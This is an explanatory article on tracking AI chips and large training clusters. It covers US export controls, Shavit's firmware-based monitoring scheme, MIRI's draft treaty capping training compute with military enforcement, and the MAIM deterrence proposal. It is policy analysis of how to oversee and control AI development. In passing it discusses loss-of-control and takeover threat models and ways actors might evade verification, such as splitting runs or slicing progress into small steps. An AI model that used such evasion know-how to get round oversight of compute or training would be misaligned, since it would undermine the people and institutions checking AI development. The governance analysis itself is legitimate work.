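# Tracking AI chips to find large training clusters, and the proposals for acting against unauthorised ones

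## Why AI chips can be counted and clusters can be seen

AI chip tracking means keeping a record of who owns the specialised processors used for modern artificial intelligence and where they are. Governments and researchers want this record for different purposes. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China and wants to know whether they arrive there anyway. Some researchers and campaigners want a treaty to limit or halt the training of more capable models, and its parties would need a way to detect violations. Other strategists expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, which requires each state to be able to find the others' facilities. Parts of the chip industry oppose any compulsory tracking. Much of the disagreement depends on how many chips a training run needs, who makes them, and how easy it is to spot a building full of them.

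### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, are well-known examples. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) decide what to count by looking for features such as circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices and very fast memory. Gaming cards have some of the same features, but their links to other chips, which matter for training, are slower. Shavit (2023) uses this difference to separate them from AI chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

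A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training finds useful values for the weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the network, measure the error in the output, and make a small correction to every weight. They repeat this for batch after batch, thousands or millions of times. A large network's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips, which must exchange results throughout training. A training cluster is a group of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. Training the largest models takes weeks or months.

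Running a finished model, called inference, uses the weights without changing them and needs far less traffic between chips than training does. Shavit points out that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Tracking chips can therefore affect whether somebody manages to create a model, but it does little about one already in circulation.

### How many chips a training run needs

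The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. The number of chips a run needs is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip performs in a day, then divided by the number of days the run lasts. Shavit did this calculation for runs lasting a year, and the same method gives the figures for 90 days.

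| Model | Total FLOP | H100s, one-year run | H100s, 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 40 |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 330 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 1,280 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 16,300 |
| Projected model, 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 412,000 | 1.7 million |

These numbers are calculated as if every chip ran at its full rated speed all the time. Real clusters run slower, so actual runs need more chips. A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Little more than ten H100s could repeat GPT-3's training in a year, and nobody proposes tracking clusters that small. The case for watching clusters applies to models near the frontier, which a small cluster would take decades to train.

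Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, converts chips by comparing how many operations per second they perform on 8-bit numbers. Its figures imply that one B200 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s. The unit makes it easy to add up a stockpile, but it leaves out memory and networking, so poorly connected chips are less useful for training than their total suggests.

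### The size of the largest clusters

The largest known cluster in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it had 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the closely related H200s, and that its hardware cost about $7 billion. It needed roughly 300 megawatts (MW), the same amount of power as 250,000 households. This is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the other equipment on the site.

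At the same rate, 10,000 chips need about 15 MW, enough to make their operator a conspicuous industrial customer. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs 1.5 MW, the demand of some 1,250 households, and would not stand out in this way. Newer chips can draw more power each, but Pilz and colleagues found that computing performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025.

The energy efficiency of leading clusters has improved more slowly than their performance has grown, so they need more power. Over the same years, their performance doubled every nine months, with about half of the growth coming from more chips and half from better ones, while their power needs doubled roughly every year. Epoch AI finds faster growth since August 2024, with the record for the largest single site doubling every seven months.

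By November 2026 the largest AI data center by power capacity was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 followed at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene at about 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only computing equipment. Cooling and other losses add 20% to 40%, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 300 MW of Colossus. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028 if construction goes to plan.

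Epoch AI finds large AI data centres through company announcements, news reports and social media, then studies satellite images and building permits. When it knows the number and type of chips, it estimates a site's power use by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it often has to estimate power from the cooling equipment visible from above. Epoch says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

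That is good evidence that outsiders can measure a very large site once they know where to look, but weaker evidence that they can find every site. Most of the owners on the list advertised their projects, and Epoch AI says that data centres below 100 MW are harder to find and can add up to a lot of power. The dataset that Pilz and colleagues built from public sources covered only 10–20% of the world's AI cluster capacity, though it included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

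### A narrow supply chain

AI chips are easier to count when they are made than later, because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them. Its V100 supplied more than 90% of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded for 2019 to 2021, and its H100 passed 50% by July 2024. Google, Amazon and AMD design competing chips. Nvidia owns no factory to make its chips, so TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates its leading AI products.

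TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern onto silicon wafers. For the finest patterns it buys machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have made nearly all of this memory. By Shavit's count, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could produce chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range that suits efficient AI training, as of 2023.

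A registry could therefore begin at a small number of factories. Chips are harder to track after they leave, because more companies cut and package chips than fabricate them, and finished servers pass through assemblers, distributors and cloud firms. China is also building its own supply chain around Huawei's Ascend chips, and a count taken at TSMC would miss its growing output. A new registry also wouldn't automatically include chips already sold. Hundreds of thousands were in use by 2023, and Shavit doubted that governments could locate all of them.

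### US export controls since 2022

The United States has exploited this narrow supply chain since 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, imposed controls on advanced chips and the computers that contain them, as BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts. In October 2023 BIS stopped defining a controlled chip by the speed of its links and adopted performance density instead. It also widened the licence requirement to 43 countries to block purchases through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide,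 but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy by moving exports of the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions include testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold for use in the United States. BIS (2026) tightened the policy again in November 2026 with a rule, detailed in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), against getting round the controls by renting computing power in third countries. Since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre provides companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country with more than 12 million units of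 "total processing performance". TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), equates that to about 750 H100s. The rule also introduces licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. The most advanced chips remain barred from China, and bills before Congress, such as the Chip Security Act, would add tracking of the chips themselves.

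### Shavit's proposal for monitoring training

Export controls govern where chips go but put few limits on what a lawful owner does with them. Much of the later work on that problem starts from Shavit's paper, which takes nuclear inspection as its model. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and since 1970 inspectors have checked which of the two a country is doing. Shavit asked what a government, or a foreign rival, would need to check in the same way that nobody had used a large stock of AI chips for a forbidden training run.

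The proposed monitoring has three parts. Firmware, the built-in software that controls each chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory and log a short digital fingerprint of it. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run at the data centre, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors could then re-run short stretches of the training to test whether the transcript leads to the logged fingerprint, using a sealed cluster that both sides trust so that no trade secrets leak. Governments would track each chip through the supply chain from the factory and keep a directory of owners, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

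Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips, because finding one chip used in a run is enough to catch it. If a share *q* of an owner's chips holds incriminating snapshots, the chance that *s* random checks all miss them is (1 − *q*)^*s*. To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors therefore need at least log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) checks. If an owner with 100,000 H100s carried out a year-long run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would occupy about 4% of the chips, and some 60 checks over the year would give a 90% chance of detection. For a run the size of GPT-3, inspectors would need more than 24,000 checks of the same owner's chips. These detection probabilities apply to runs of about twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

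Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP across a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021, so the staffing looks manageable. But Shavit acknowledged that nobody had a proven method of telling a true transcript from a forged one, or a training run from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, the plan relies on physical inspection as well as remote reports.

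The plan also has a political limit. Shavit assumed that an owner would break the rule only if it could still appear to comply, and treated refusing an inspection as a sign of guilt. A state that openly refuses has in a sense been detected, but that does not stop its training run.

### What makes a facility "rogue"

A facility becomes rogue by breaching a rule or operating outside one, not because of its chips or building. Training a useful model takes the same hardware as training a dangerous one, and Shavit notes that the two may differ only in code and data. The relevant rules differ between the proposals for acting against rogue facilities.

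Whether chips need a US export licence can depend on who buys them and who uses them, as well as where they are. US law may permit a data centre in Europe to buy a batch of chips but require a licence for the same batch if the buyer is a European subsidiary of a Chinese company. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of May 2026 confirming that the requirement covers such subsidiaries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can come to need authorisation if the operator starts renting enough of their capacity to Chinese firms, so a facility can fall into breach without any chip moving.

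Under a treaty limit, by contrast, states would agree on a maximum number of chips or FLOP, and any cluster above it would be in breach, regardless of who owned it or where the chips came from. A state that never signed would not be bound by the limit, but its clusters would worry the signatories most.

The remaining kind of rule is a red line, which one state sets for another without asking for its consent. A facility that crosses it may be legal in its own country and break no agreement. An export regulator needs to know who owns and uses the chips, and a treaty inspector needs to know how many there are and what they have computed. A state enforcing a red line has to judge what its rival is trying to build.

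## A global halt with every chip tracked and force as the last resort

Under the strictest proposal, states that joined a treaty would stop training more capable AI models and would hold every other state to the same limit, by force if all else failed. The proposal's supporters believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would kill everyone if it were built with today's methods, no matter who built it or why. On this view, a ban fails if even one capable country stays outside it.

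### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, thought this far too little. He replied in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), where he argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, and that humanity could not learn from a failed first attempt because it would not survive one.

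Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters, track every GPU sold (GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip) and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

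Some critics read this as a call for nuclear first strikes. Yudkowsky replied in later posts that he meant conventional strikes and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The nuclear risk he had in mind came from retaliation. He gave the example of Russia building a large cluster and threatening a nuclear response to any attack on it. Allies who believed the cluster might kill everyone would attack anyway, he argued, so they should announce this well in advance. Otherwise Russia might go ahead, expecting them to back down. He thought this kind of uncertainty had started both world wars.

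Yudkowsky also conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that an alliance prepared to strike an outsider would be extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He presented his policy as what survival would require, though he did not expect governments to adopt it.

The policy looks more or less reasonable depending heavily on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. One reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that the policy made sense for someone who put the chance above 99%, but called it insane for someone who put it below 20%. At lower estimates, the case depends on how much of the danger a single strike would remove. A nuclear war, once begun, would certainly kill people, but any one cluster might never have produced a dangerous model.

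### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to enforcement in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggested limiting unmonitored hardware to about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. If intelligence agencies found a secret data centre in a country outside the agreement, the allied powers would first ask the country to stop and explain that they would otherwise have to destroy the site. If it refused, they would use cyberattacks, sabotage or conventional air strikes, even if the country threatened a nuclear response.

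The book's online supplement, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that members of both houses of Congress had asked its authors for concrete proposals. It says they are not policy experts and offers a preliminary treaty written by MIRI's technical governance team. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already contained draft articles for a moratorium above a set amount of computing power. MIRI's team published a much fuller version of its treaty in November 2025. This version dropped the earlier draft's powerful central authority and gave most of the verification work to the United States and China, which already have large intelligence services.

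### Limits on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes an agreement with fifteen articles, each with a commentary and a list of historical precedents. Its parties would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval beforehand and supervision during training, while smaller runs would need neither.

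The ban would prohibit training another model with as much compute as PaLM, but would still allow one with as much as GPT-3. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, used about three times the permitted amount. By then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running these models. They would instead prohibit anyone from giving an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training, which they call post-training.

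They would rather limit a model's abilities than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They therefore set the ceiling on computing below the level at which they expect danger, partly to leave a margin in case training methods improve. They describe all their numbers as best guesses.

### The limit of 16 chips

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals. It would apply to memory as well as speed, which would make it harder to spread a large run over many small groups of chips. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same task.

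Scher and colleagues chose the number by working out how long a forbidden run would take. They assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its rated speed for 8-bit numbers. Sixteen of them would need 10²² / (16 × 10¹⁵) seconds, or about a week, to reach the level at which supervision starts, and a hundred times as long, two years, to reach the banned level. The table gives the times for clusters of other sizes, and how soon after the agreement takes effect the authorities should have registered all clusters above each size.

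| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore finish a banned run in under two weeks. Its power use would not make it conspicuous, so the authorities would have to find it through sales records, interviews, inspections and informants. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Article V gives each party 120 days to locate, register and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the plan for carrying this out allows two years for clusters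 of between 16 and 100 chips.

Companies would still own their chips. A large data centre could stay in place, with inspectors and monitoring equipment on site. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers do. Parties would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any AI chips. They would treat a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

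At the monitored sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running only existing models or doing other permitted work. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat a sample of the declared computations. They could also replace fast connections between chips with slow ones, which would permit inference but not training. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

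### Restrictions on research

A fixed limit on FLOP becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments also restrict research into more efficient training methods, training across multiple sites, better AI chips and new ways of making them. Work on applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis could continue.

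To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to follow. This check is weaker than counting chips. The team also estimates that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and admits that a project on an entirely different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

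### How the United States and China would share control

An Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and maintain a list of approved training techniques. The Body's director-general could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

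Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would submit the code and training data in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A French company training a modest language model in France would therefore need American and Chinese permission. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

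Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting which countries have the most power. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect most other governments to join, either to gain security and access to chips or to avoid sanctions. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

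A party that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, but the Council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. If the Council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. To compensate for this veto, the proposal would have each country run its own verification effort, using satellites, intercepted communications and informants, with full access to the technical body's data. Parties would promise not to interfere with this surveillance and would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

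### Chip production and sales

The parties would monitor new chips from the factory to the data centre. The technical body would coordinate checks on plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, and on the companies that test, package and assemble the finished products. Any plant the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also limit total annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

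Sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval. Sales to states outside the agreement would have a presumption of denial, so the authorities would refuse them unless there was a strong reason for an exception. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can supply a country for much longer. Selling these machines would need the Council's unanimous approval, even between parties.

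Only members could own AI chips and the plants that make them, which gives governments a reason to join. Non-members could still rent computing power in a member country, under the same monitoring as everyone else, unless the members later decided to forbid it.

### The enforcement ladder

A dispute between parties would begin with a formal question. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the Council then found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make the government give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions.

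Article XII applies to both members and non-members. If there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to, a member may take actions that are "necessary and proportionate" to prevent it. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Further actions can include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development", the seizure of chips and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

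Several conditions are meant to prevent abuse. A government that attacks must publicly explain its purpose and targets as soon as security permits, and state when it will stop. It may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime, and it must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Other parties promise not to retaliate against a qualifying attack or treat it as aggression, but a target that never joined has not promised this.

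A government could attack without the Council's permission, because the Council reviews each action afterwards. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against its own strike. Under the definitions in Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an unauthorised run on the scale of PaLM could in principle justify force once other measures had failed.

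Scher and colleagues argue that stating the consequences explicitly strengthens deterrence, because a government that knows them is less likely to start unauthorised work. Abecassis, one of the lead authors, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. The draft agreement bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and extends that right to attacks made before the danger has materialised.

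The precedents for Article XII come mainly from efforts to stop nuclear and other weapons programmes:

- The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.
- The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010.
- Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.
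- After Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors, a bombing campaign in 1998 aimed to reduce its ability to make weapons of mass destruction.

Scher and colleagues say that precedents show that a measure is politically possible, not that it will work. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these cases provide little guidance on the nuclear-armed holdout in Yudkowsky's example.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would remain subject to Article XII after leaving. The paper acknowledges that this would be difficult to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme despite UN sanctions.

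### Replies to objections

Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that governments should prepare for a halt of decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Governments could end the halt early if the work went well. Many people who worry about advanced AI would prefer a short pause, and Scher and colleagues agree that five years might reduce the risk substantially. Some researchers hope to shorten the pause by having AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that systems strong enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous.

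Because of the same uncertainty, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against waiting for clearer evidence while merely keeping open the option of stopping later. It argues that once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control who runs it, which would take more invasive measures.

Others object that the plan has no way to end the ban. In an online discussion of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one commenter replied that the agreement's governing body could change the rules as circumstances changed. The text suggests conditions for lifting the ban, including years of demonstrated success in controlling AI systems and a consensus that the methods work. Both Council members would have to agree that these conditions had been met, which neither is obliged to do.

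Scher and colleagues also argue that old chips are worth searching for even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the world total. By their figures, 10,000 unregistered H100s could finish a banned training run in little more than a day. They do not think voluntary registration would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Software updates cannot replace the search either, because owners can decline to install them.

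Because the plan leaves so many chips in use, a country that expelled the inspectors could quickly restart large training runs. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time to keep the benefits of existing AI, and trust that inspections and a credible threat of force will make up for it. Their plan therefore needs the threat to stay credible for as long as the halt lasts.

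The authors partly concede the charge that the plan invites authoritarian rule, acknowledging that governments could misuse centralised computing, inspections and records of what researchers do. They consider the present course worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research, and they propose narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. This reply is convincing only if superintelligence is near and would concentrate power to that degree. If it is distant, the world would live under the new powers for decades while avoiding little harm.

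### Political support in 2026

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They believe this would change if leaders understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be reason enough to act. They also list the drawbacks of a halt, including lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead.

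They propose that the two governments start with smaller steps, first making a joint declaration and tracking chips at home. The governments would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about data centres and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after that. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, kept the fifteen articles and the thresholds of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

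Support for a slower pace grew that autumn, although the proposals were much milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These resemble the early steps in MIRI's sequence but are far from an agreement to count chips or cap training. The next day Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News (2026) in *Trump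 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*.

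## Deterrence by threatened sabotage between rival states

MIRI's treaty cannot begin until the United States and China sign it, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a kind of restraint that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They expect rival powers to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to AI dominance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

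### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a government that learns a rival is close to building superintelligence faces a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival can control the system. If the rival keeps control, it may gain weapons that nobody else can match, and perhaps a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone. Promises would do little to reassure the government. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

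The threat depends on how far one country leads the other, not on how advanced either is. A lead of a few months matters little while progress is steady, but it could matter a great deal if the leading country handed its AI research over to AI systems, which might then do years of work in months. Hendrycks and Khoja call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and consider it the most plausible path to dominance.

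The next premise is that rivals can find and disable such a project. The data centres that train the best models are too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to steal their secrets, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow them down relative to their competitors.

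If both premises hold, a government that tries to gain dominance should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished. The government would lose its investment and might start a war, so it has good reason not to try. This applies to every major power, including the United States.

Critics had trouble telling whether this was a prediction or a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raised the question in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* without taking a side. A defender of the original paper replied under their article that it was both. He argued that states already have the means and motive to sabotage each other's projects, and that they should also work to keep those projects vulnerable as the technology changes.

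### The escalation ladder

The paper arranges the possible responses in order of severity:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival's AI projects.
2. Agents or hackers covertly degrade training runs.
3. The state openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or the systems they depend on.
4. It physically attacks the data centres.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state that starts with milder measures gives its rival a chance to back down and finds out whether those measures work. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state can use early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line, if diplomacy has failed to do so.

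The last step, threatening unrelated targets, is what strategists call deterrence by punishment, which aims to leave the rival worse off even if its project succeeds. Sabotaging the project is instead deterrence by denial, because it makes the project less likely to succeed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique published a month after the paper, notes that strategists often regard denial as more stable, provided that the state making the threat can carry it out.

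### Measures to steady the standoff

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect deterrence by threatened sabotage to be stable without further measures. They want governments to say which kinds of project would provoke them, and to refine these red lines through continuing talks. They also want governments to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Finally, they recommend that governments accept inspections and other forms of transparency, so that a rival could tell a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that only runs a consumer chatbot.

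The paper also discourages governments from hardening their AI projects against sabotage, since rivals could read this as preparation for a bid for dominance. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a late-2025 review of the debate, explains that in practice a government that favoured MAIM might decide against the highest level of cybersecurity for its AI companies, so that rivals could see what they were doing.

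This scheme does not fit terrorists and other small groups, because they may have no large data centre to threaten. The paper recommends non-proliferation for these groups instead. Governments would track advanced chips, as they do the materials for nuclear weapons, and keep them from unauthorised buyers. They would also protect finished models from theft. Protecting models is hard to reconcile with the advice on hardening, because the weaknesses that let a rival state into a laboratory may let criminals in too.

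### How MAIM differs from a treaty halt

Under MAIM, the trigger for sabotage is a bid for dominance rather than a fixed limit like the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's treaty. A rival has to recognise such a bid from what the project is doing. Many ordinary commercial training runs would break the treaty without giving anyone a reason for sabotage. Conversely, a fleet of AI systems doing research could give a rival a reason for sabotage without exceeding the treaty's limit, because much of its computing goes to running finished models, which a limit on the size of a training run does not cover.

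The two schemes also differ in who enforces them. The treaty's council reviews what its members do, whereas under MAIM each power watches its rivals and decides alone when to act, without claiming authority over third countries. MAIM allows ordinary AI development to continue, and the paper urges the United States to stay competitive.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the same dangerous capabilities that are supposed to trigger it. Without verification, they argue, each side would suspect the other of secretly continuing and would therefore continue too. This objection is weaker against MIRI's treaty, which provides for inspectors and permits attacks on violators. Hendrycks and Khoja have since moved closer to MIRI's position. They say that the minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaty, but the more stable forms include verification and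 enforcement.

The paper treats the standoff as temporary. It should give states some years to build the means to check on each other. The paper's preferred outcome is a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with an agreement on how to share the benefits.

### Whether rivals can see the red line

After the paper appeared, Hendrycks drew a more specific red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expected such a project to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

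Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival could tell when a push for superintelligence had begun, because a country could move forward in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a problem they call "salami slicing". MIRI adds that the speed-up AI gives researchers will grow smoothly, and that a model trained to write better software will usually also be better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. A foreign intelligence agency has to judge all this from outside, when even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and often improve it considerably after training.

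Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this argument circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. To get inspections, the state might have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI services or targets outside AI, which looks much more like blackmail.

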